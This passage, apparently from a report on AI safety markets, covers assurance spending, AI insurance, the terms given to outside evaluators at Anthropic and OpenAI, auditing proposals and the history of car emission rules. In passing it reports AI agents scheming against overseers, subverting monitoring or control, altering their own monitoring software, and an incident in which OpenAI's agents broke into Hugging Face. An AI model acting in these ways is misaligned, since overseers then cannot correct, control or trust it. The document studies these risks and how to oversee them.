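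The forecasters don't agree on the size of the wider AI software market either. Forrester says governance will account for 7 percent of AI software spending in 2030, which implies a total of about $226 billion. Gartner puts AI software spending in 2026 at about twice that.

Gartner's own figure for governance platforms in 2026 also changed, falling 44 percent between February and August to $275 million. The August release doesn't explain the change. Outsiders also can't easily check the methods behind commercial forecasts. A single-user copy of the 360iResearch report, for example, costs $3,939.

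We can't tell from these totals what a business would pay for safety by itself, because customers buy it together with dashboards, support and legal cover. Researchers could estimate this with a choice experiment in which buyers pick between products that differ in price and in one safety feature. List prices would also help, but of the six commercial red-teaming vendors, only Enkrypt AI publishes them. Its listed paid plans cost $149 and $1,499 a month (about $1,800 and $18,000 a year).

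### Why businesses buy fewer outside checks

Businesses seem more willing to test their own systems than to let outsiders test them. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that companies underuse independent assurance, and that regulation, liability or market expectations drive the existing demand. It attributes the underuse partly to the quality of the assurers, which fits the lemons problem.

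Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, also lists unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness, and worries about exposing proprietary systems as obstacles. Pratt reports a poll from a workshop that Partnership on AI co-hosted in Glasgow, which asked what would raise demand. Of 76 respondents, 46 percent chose legislation and 41 percent chose transparency measures, such as public registers of AI uses and incident reports. Fewer chose insurance. Among attendees, 52 percent named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. The attendees are not neutral, since many would benefit from a law requiring assurance, but they know the market well, and few seem to expect it to grow quickly without help.

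Assurers told Pratt that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service, yet Promptfoo sells continuous monitoring as one of the main features of its paid version. One explanation is that companies want to monitor their systems without involving outsiders. Software on a company's own servers reports faults only to the company, while an outside assurer sees confidential material and may write something that a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer later asks to read.

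Regulation also seems to increase demand for governance software. Gartner bases its February forecast largely on regulation, which it expects to reach 75 percent of the world's economies by 2030. It also surveyed 360 organisations in 2025 and found that those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance. But a company that takes governance seriously is more likely both to buy a platform and to govern its AI well, so the survey doesn't show that the platforms work.

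### Whether ordinary demand can pay for protection against extreme risks

If businesses mostly buy protection for themselves, it may seem unlikely that the market will do much about AI systems escaping human control. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, an evaluator of frontier models, is more optimistic. Hobbhahn, in *The case for AGI safety products*, argues that some tools can both make a profit and make much more powerful AI systems safer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.)

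The argument depends on two kinds of transfer, the first of which is from today's systems to future ones. Hobbhahn expects the AI systems that automate AI research to be scaled-up versions of current models, so tools for running evaluations or controlling agents should still work on them, perhaps with some changes. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI has less reason to accept this.

The second is from common problems to rare ones. A business that uses AI coding agents wants to know if one is about to delete a database or leak a password. Safety researchers want to know if an agent is scheming, meaning pursuing aims that it hides from its overseers. Both need a record of what the agent did, a reliable way to spot trouble and a way to stop it. Access controls that companies use against dishonest employees would also limit what a misaligned model could do.

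Hobbhahn considers agent monitoring the clearest case and also lists evaluations, red-teaming, computer security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Apollo Research has acted on the idea by starting to build tools to monitor and control coding agents and by leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

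Such products could bring in a lot of money. Hobbhahn notes that IT security is about 5 to 10 percent of the IT market and thinks AI safety could plausibly reach a similar share as AI takes over more of the economy. To get there, the share of AI spending that goes to securing AI would have to grow roughly 50- to 90-fold, based on Gartner's figures. Investors can also supply more capital than donors may be able to, and Hobbhahn expects that automated safety research could soon use $10 million to $100 million worth of computing.

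Critics worry that such tools will mainly make AI more profitable. If a company hesitates to use AI agents because they are unreliable, a good monitor lets it use more of them, which earns the developers of the underlying models more revenue. Promptfoo's founders described security as the "largest blocker" to releasing AI products, which supports this concern. Defenders can fairly reply that a small monitoring company adds little to what hundreds of researchers at frontier developers already do to improve their models' capabilities, but this doesn't address the extra revenue. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the monitor reduces the chance of a disaster, which sales figures don't measure.

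A second objection is that customers will steer the work towards their own problems. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay that mostly defends commercial safety work, quotes Kat Woods's view that nonprofits distort incentives slightly and for-profits "massively", because customers care about their own lives and not about improving the world. Suppose a monitoring company can either reduce false alarms about leaked passwords or get better at detecting deception by agents. Customers complain about false alarms every week, but most will never knowingly see an agent deceive its overseers, so they have no reason to ask for better detection.

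Hobbhahn accepts that short-term profit can pull a company "sideways" and, in a comment the essay quotes, fears that each step away from the mission will be easy to rationalise. The essay replies that nonprofits have problems too. They depend on a few donors, and a useless research project can go on for years, whereas a company at least learns something when nobody buys its product.

The essay's own examples suggest that the market fails when the people harmed are not a company's customers. xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, and many of the victims were not xAI's customers. According to the essay, xAI restricted the feature only after California's attorney general had opened an investigation.

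The second objection seems stronger the more a tool needs separate work for rare failures. Logs and access controls probably transfer well, because they work much the same way whatever the agent's motives. A detector tuned on ordinary coding mistakes may miss deliberate deception. The wave of acquisitions adds another difficulty, because a startup's founders may care about extreme risks but its buyer can set different priorities.

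### How insurance creates demand for testing

An insurer that covers AI accidents has a reason to want fewer of them. This insurance fills gaps in ordinary policies. Insurers wrote many of their standard policies before chatbots were common, so it can be unclear whether a policy pays when a chatbot gives a customer false information. Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026.

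A business whose policy has such an exclusion can carry the risk itself or buy specialist cover. Munich Re has insured companies against underperforming AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the startup Armilla began selling liability cover for AI failures, backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. To get the certificate, a company has to put the required safeguards in place and let outsiders test its agent regularly. The certificate helps the underwriter decide whether to offer cover and at what price. The company can also show the certificate to customers.

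A hypothetical example shows how this can lead a company to test. An AI agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss that its maker must pay for, so the expected loss is $100,000. A yearly test, which costs $40,000 including repairs, cuts the chance to 0.8 percent and the expected loss to $40,000. Insurers add 20 percent to the expected loss for their costs and profit.

| The company's situation | Yearly cost without the test | Yearly cost with the test | Does it test? |
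|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, able to pay the full loss | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Insured, same premium either way | $120,000 | $160,000 | No |
| Insured, lower premium if it tests | $120,000 | $88,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, only $1 million in assets | $20,000 | $48,000 | No |

In the second row, insurance makes things worse because the company no longer pays for accidents and so has no financial reason to prevent them. This problem is called moral hazard. In the third row, the insurer solves it by charging $48,000 with the test and $120,000 without it.

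Trout lists other ways for an insurer to limit moral hazard. It can make the insured company bear part of each loss, inspect the company's work, refuse to cover companies that don't follow a standard, and reject claims from those that break the terms of the policy. Insurers can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if these measures raise the level of care by more than moral hazard lowers it.

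The last row shows a judgment-proof company, which could lose at most $1 million. If it had full cover, it would test to get the cheaper premium. But testing and insurance would cost it $88,000 a year, compared with an expected loss of $20,000 with neither, so it has little reason to buy the insurance. A law or a large customer would have to require insurance before underwriting could create demand for testing.

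An insurer can also learn faster than its clients which tests work, because it sees the accidents of many companies. With 500 clients like the one in the example, it would expect 10 claims a year if the tests did nothing and 4 if they worked. What it learns could help with the lemons problem in the market for evaluations.

### When insurance fails to make AI safer

Competition between insurers can undo the benefit. Suppose a new insurer offers the company in the third row full cover for $80,000 without requiring a test. The company now pays $88,000 for testing and insurance, so it switches and stops testing. The new insurer loses $20,000 a year on average, but claims are rare, so it may not notice for years. Trout cites research on other industries in which insurers underpriced risk to gain market share, and even encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information to avoid liability.

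Insurers also need tests they can trust. Partnership on AI says insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for increasing the use of assurance, because insurers can't do much for the assurance industry until it is more developed. Better tests would make risks easier to price, and more insurance would bring testers more work, but insurers and testers are each partly waiting for the other to develop.

Past claims are a poor guide to future losses if the insured companies all depend on the same few models. A flaw in one popular model could cause hundreds of accidents in the same week after years with almost none. According to Trout, insurers' success depends partly on the size, concentration and predictability of losses.

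Insurance is easiest to sell for the risks where it can do the least to improve safety. Trout finds that it can do much less for small risks and for harm to a company's own customers, where market pressure already does more to encourage safety. It could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, but insurers typically exclude those risks. A policy that covers a chatbot's bad answers may be useful to the buyer without making other people much safer.

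Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover all of these developers. With no competitors, it would have no reason to underprice risk to win customers. The mandate would also bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, known as pure captives. Trout thinks a single specialised insurer is unlikely to emerge unless governments intervene. AIUC could gain from a growing insurance market, although it did not fund Trout's research.

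Partnership on AI is more cautious and expects insurance to mainly cover legal liability. If victims can't trace the harm to a company or the law gives them no claim, the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to ask for a test.

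## Frontier developers and their outside evaluators

Evaluators of the most capable AI models have only a handful of possible clients, whereas a vendor that tests ordinary chatbots can look for another customer if it loses one, and its customers have many vendors to choose from. In early 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studied the risk that AI agents inside frontier developers might act against the developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An evaluator that falls out with one of these companies can't get access to that company's unreleased models elsewhere.

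### What the evaluators supply and who pays them

For that study, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning text, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Later in the year, METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

Other evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research looks for scheming, and its *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire uses interpretability to find out what happens inside a model during training. SecureBio, a nonprofit, checks Anthropic's claims about biological and chemical weapons.

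METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Its funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. However, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that developers gave METR computing credits and access to non-public models.

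Transluce is also a nonprofit that raises money from donors. Apollo Research is now a for-profit company with a monitoring product called Watcher, so it may want to sell to companies whose models it assesses. Goodfire is venture-backed, and Anthropic was among its investors in 2025. According to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

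The consulting firm Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Less than a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

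Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. At that minimum, Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, or about 7 percent of what Gartner expects all businesses to spend on securing AI in 2026.

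Refusing a developer's money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR would lose no income by offending Anthropic, but Anthropic could still decide not to invite it back.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and promised to embed outside evaluators as a first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access.

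Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. The team keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

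METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed, so readers know to trust the published conclusion less.

The agreement followed a dispute over publication. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open, according to NDTV.

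Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic is also developing an intermediate level, where evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without permission, subject to redactions.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners away, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can do no more than publish its findings.

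### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi describe what each will do. METR's assignment concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader assessment of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
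| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

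Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence that supports a conclusion, and Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects that conclusion.

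Stricter terms apply to what Apollo learns from conversations with employees. If an engineer mentions that a colleague switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from logs. But OpenAI has a say in which logs Apollo sees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

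Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. The right may soon be useful, since Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

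Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessment teams.

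OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Narrow assessments can still be useful. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it examines, and thezvi considers all four organisations good choices but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

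Assessors who get more access also need more time to use it, or they could miss a great deal. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, but they had only six days on site over three visits. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

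### Why developers agree to outside evaluation

Developers get useful information from evaluators. In July and August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

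The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions. METR had more freedom in its study of four companies earlier in the year, when it told readers whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions.

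Developers gain less from letting the public see unfavourable results, though reputation gives them some reason to do so. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable without revealing information that could help criminals or competitors. A trusted evaluator can inspect the confidential evidence and publish its conclusions. Those conclusions also help a careful developer distinguish itself from a careless one.

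Incidents have made outside evaluation more urgent. The Hugging Face attack prompted a series of admissions of similar failures, and Altman made his promise after details of the attack had become public. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors, but negotiations had been going on for weeks, so the lawsuit can't be the main reason for the agreements. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access.

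Rivalry may also have played a part. Altman made his pledge in response to Amodei's, and a developer that refuses outside evaluation looks worse once a competitor has accepted it. But METR's earlier study began in February, so neither rivalry nor the summer's incidents can explain it.

Developers also expect governments to demand more outside evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its assessments partly as a way to meet that pledge. Some developers already have agreements with the US government for testing before release, and California is planning for onsite verifiers. A company that starts early can influence how such checks work.

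Some developers want governments to require frontier developers to engage external evaluators, as Anthropic (2026) proposed in June. The requirement would impose similar costs on competitors, so a developer that paid for careful testing would be at less of a disadvantage.

### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers unusually direct evidence. Some industrial plants there have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in collaboration with the regulator.

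The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, of which the researchers randomly selected 233 for the new system. They then made three main changes:

- **Random assignment:** Plants could no longer pick a lenient auditor.
- **Central payment:** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so they had no reason to please the plant.
- **Back-checks:** A separate team revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.

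In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The ordinary system had produced mostly false readings. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (airborne dust and soot), but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the difference came from the incentives rather than from which firms took part. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

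The experiment shows that auditors' incentives can matter a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. The researchers introduced the main changes together, so central payment might have done little without random assignment or back-checks.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy for frontier AI. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their size or computing power, and an independent body could hire the evaluators. Collecting the money would be simple because there are so few developers. Anthropic could then stop paying Accenture directly, but Accenture would still have an interest in staying on good terms with a major supplier.

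Random assignment is harder when few evaluators can do a given job. Gujarat's auditors took standard measurements, so one could replace another. SecureBio can't easily replace Goodfire, because expertise in biological weapons is of little use for studying a model's internal workings. If only two organisations can do a job and one is excluded because it sells products to the developer, only one candidate remains and the choice can't be random. An independent body could still choose the evaluator, which would at least take the decision away from the developer.

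Back-checks, in which a second team repeats a test, could work well for some AI evaluations. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for the second team to test. Broader judgments are harder to check. Two competent teams could disagree about whether training encouraged a model to deceive its overseers, and there is no measurement they could repeat to settle the matter.

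Gujarat also had legal pollution limits and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding them, so honest reports gave plants a reason to clean up. A frontier developer that gets a bad report may face only embarrassment.

The most important difference may be how the evaluations fail. In Gujarat, auditors could measure the pollution but reported false numbers. METR and Apollo seem less likely to invent results, because they have reputations to protect and their reports get close public scrutiny. A bigger risk is that a developer shows them only part of what they need to see. Even a randomly assigned, centrally paid evaluator could then truthfully report everything it saw and still miss the problem.

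### The proposal in Frontier AI Auditing

Brundage and colleagues address auditors' incentives and access. By frontier AI auditing they mean that outsiders rigorously check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its products and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. To do this, auditors would see a great deal of the developer's confidential information, under arrangements that keep it from leaking.

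An audit would cover four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. A test of a single model can miss dangers that come from how the company uses it. For example, a model might behave well in tests while the company lets it change the software that monitors it.

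Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend AAL-1, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, as a starting point for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

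Auditors would take even less on trust at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, so Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to develop the necessary methods.

METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than any access OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI's assessors see more than earlier outside testers usually did, but each looks at a limited part of the company. Stating an assurance level in each report would make this difference clear to readers who don't study the contracts.

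To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that developers can't shop for favourable terms. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and call for work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and could do for AI evaluations some of what the back-checks did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when a company changes its systems enough to make the findings unreliable.

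People at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and their organisations could gain work if governments adopt it. They also know from experience how developers limit access. The extra checks on auditors they recommend would apply to their own organisations too.

Brundage and colleagues recommend using insurance and public procurement to encourage audits, but doubt that market forces and procurement rules will be enough on their own. Voluntary agreements also have limits, since nothing obliged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise.

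## Car emission rules that required technology not yet on the market

A law can require safety equipment that no company sells yet. The best-known example of such a technology-forcing standard is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave carmakers less than four years to cut two major pollutants by 90 percent. They missed the original deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

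### Why few people would pay for cleaner cars

A driver who pays for a cleaner engine breathes almost the same air as before, because nearly all the smog comes from other people's cars. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that consumers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so the government had to shape the market.

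In the 1960s, California had tried a gentler approach, making emission controls compulsory only after at least two developers had shown that their devices met a set limit at a reasonable price. In 1964 it approved four devices, all from independent suppliers, which triggered the requirement for 1966 models. Carmakers had said they couldn't have controls ready before the 1967 models, but they met the earlier date by changing their own engines, and the independent suppliers sold almost nothing.

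In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement barred them from sharing research on the subject. Vinsel writes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this created an "information vacuum".

### The 1975 deadline

The 1970 law limited 1975 models to 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, a tenth of what 1970 models were allowed to emit. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. A company that sold cars without approval faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost.

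Congress knew that the technology might not arrive in time, so it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits once, for one year. The EPA could do this only if the carmaker had tried in good faith to meet the limits and could show that no effective technology was available, the delay was essential to the public interest, and the National Academy of Sciences had not found that suitable technology existed.

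Five companies applied in spring 1972. The EPA had data from 500 test cars, but only one had met both limits and none had completed 50,000 miles, as Judge Leventhal (1973) explains in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, still refused a delay, because the agency's staff predicted that cars could comply by 1975. They used this formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

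The answer depended heavily on the deterioration factor. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA used an average of 0.8, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass easily with the EPA's factor (0.24 grams) but fail badly with the Academy's (0.75 grams).

The carmakers appealed, and in February 1973 the court told the EPA to reconsider. Leventhal reasoned that wrongly refusing a delay could do grave economic damage, while wrongly granting one would add little pollution, because the 1974 limits already required large cuts. The EPA therefore had to show that its predictions were reliable.

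The evidence had improved by the time Ruckelshaus decided again in April. According to the Senate Committee on Public Works' copy of the *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them met the limits. Using more cautious statistics, the EPA predicted that at least 93 percent of General Motors' sales could comply, but only 55 percent of Ford's and none of Chrysler's. The figure for the whole industry was 66 percent.

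Ruckelshaus granted the delay and set two interim standards. The stricter one applied in California, which accounted for about a tenth of the country's new car sales.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim national limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim California limit for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
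| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The California limits were strict enough to require catalysts on all ordinary cars. Every carmaker would have to learn to mass-produce cars with catalysts, but a manufacturing problem wouldn't halt car sales nationwide.

### What the catalytic converter cost and achieved

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system that uses metals such as platinum to help burn off leftover hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Ruckelshaus expected even a mediocre one to destroy about half the hydrocarbons and 80 percent of the carbon monoxide. The emission controls on a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more (roughly $1,200 in today's money) than those on a 1973 car, including $57 for the catalyst.

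Most 1975 cars sold nationwide had catalysts, including nearly all of General Motors' cars, although the EPA had thought most models outside California could meet the interim limits without them. A catalyst cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so engineers could tune the engine for better fuel economy. The widespread production stoppages that carmakers had warned about did not happen.

Lead ruins catalysts, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol. According to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, the American phase-out of leaded petrol began with these rules in 1974.

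The original limits took longer to take effect. In 1975 the White House raised concerns about health hazards from some of the new devices, and recommended in a letter that the 1975–76 limits stay in place until 1981. In 1977 Congress moved the original 1975 deadline to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* lists missed standards, postponed deadlines and court disputes among the main problems with the 1970 law as a whole. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from MECA, the trade association of emission-control suppliers, gives more weight to the substantial progress that carmakers and suppliers had made by the mid-1970s.

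The EPA estimates that new cars emit about 99 percent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models. Equitable Growth (2016) concludes that the innovation behind this drop was unlikely to start without regulation but then continued on its own. Carmakers' record before 1970 supports this conclusion, though nobody can observe what they would have done without the law.

### Why carmakers had reason to hide good news

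The law set carmakers a target in grams per mile, a deadline and a fine. It also gave suppliers a reason to prove that the target was feasible. Engelhard Industries, which made catalysts, could hope for a share of more than ten million sales a year if the deadline was not postponed.

Carmakers had the opposite incentive, because each year of delay would postpone $1.6 billion of spending ($160 a car for ten million cars). A successful test made a delay less likely, and a company that did little testing would have few successes to report. The court's ruling strengthened this incentive, because carmakers could make a case for delay simply by showing that their test cars had failed.

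The law required carmakers to act in good faith, which should have discouraged deliberate delay, but the requirement was hard to enforce. Chrysler spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as General Motors and Ford did. It had tested Engelhard's catalysts on cars with promising results, yet it signed with another supplier, UOP, whose version it had never tested on a car. Ruckelshaus found that price was a dominant influence on the choice, although UOP's catalysts saved only about $5 a car. In the decision, which the Senate Committee on Public Works published, he expressed "serious reservations" about Chrysler's good faith but accepted it, mainly because a finding of bad faith could have forced the company to close in 1975.

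Engelhard's representative testified that Chrysler had turned the company down partly because it had spoken so forcefully at the 1972 hearings. Chrysler disputed this, and Ruckelshaus couldn't determine who was right, though Engelhard's account of a key meeting seemed more likely. AI evaluators who depend on a frontier developer for access similarly risk losing it if they speak out.

Suppliers were also more believable when they spoke against their own interests. Ruckelshaus might have dismissed the carmakers' warnings about production problems, but two suppliers that would lose money from a delay gave similar warnings. This did much to persuade him to phase in catalysts.

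Rival carmakers provided even better evidence. All the Honda cars that the EPA tested easily met the original 1975 limits, using a new engine that needed no catalyst. Honda reported that it had also modified a General Motors car, the Chevrolet Vega, to meet the limits and use less fuel. Honda had shown that a clean car could be built, though American companies could still argue that switching engines would take years.

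The threat of a shutdown was less convincing. Leventhal thought the government would never close an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. If several carmakers failed, it would probably relax the limits at the last minute, which would hurt whichever company had prepared best. A penalty too severe to enforce can therefore discourage the companies closest to complying. Ford, for example, seemed to be ahead of General Motors in 1972. If General Motors had failed and the government had relaxed the limits for everyone, Ford would have been left with cars that cost more and drove worse than its rivals'.

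### California's retreat on electric cars

California's zero-emission vehicle mandate also had a measurable target and a deadline, but no supplier was close to having the necessary product, which in practice was a battery car. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required that 2 percent of the cars the seven largest carmakers offered in the state be emission-free in 1998, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003.

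In 1995 the board's expert panel concluded that advanced batteries would not be ready in time. The next year the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002, and carmakers agreed to put a small number of electric cars on the road. The board later let very clean petrol cars and hybrids count towards part of the 10 percent. Carmakers sued anyway, and a federal court blocked the rule in 2002. The board's 2003 version let carmakers meet part of their obligation by building about 250 fuel-cell cars between them.

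Catalysts had already worked in test cars when the EPA held its hearings, so carmakers mainly had to make them last and produce them in large numbers. An affordable battery with enough range needed advances that nobody knew how to deliver by 1998.

The mandate didn't fail completely, because it kept some electric-car research going. California tightened it again once batteries improved, and by 2024 about a quarter of new cars sold in the state were electric or plug-in hybrids. The mandate was only partly responsible, since phones, laptops and foreign subsidies also helped make batteries cheaper.

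### Volkswagen's cars that recognised a test

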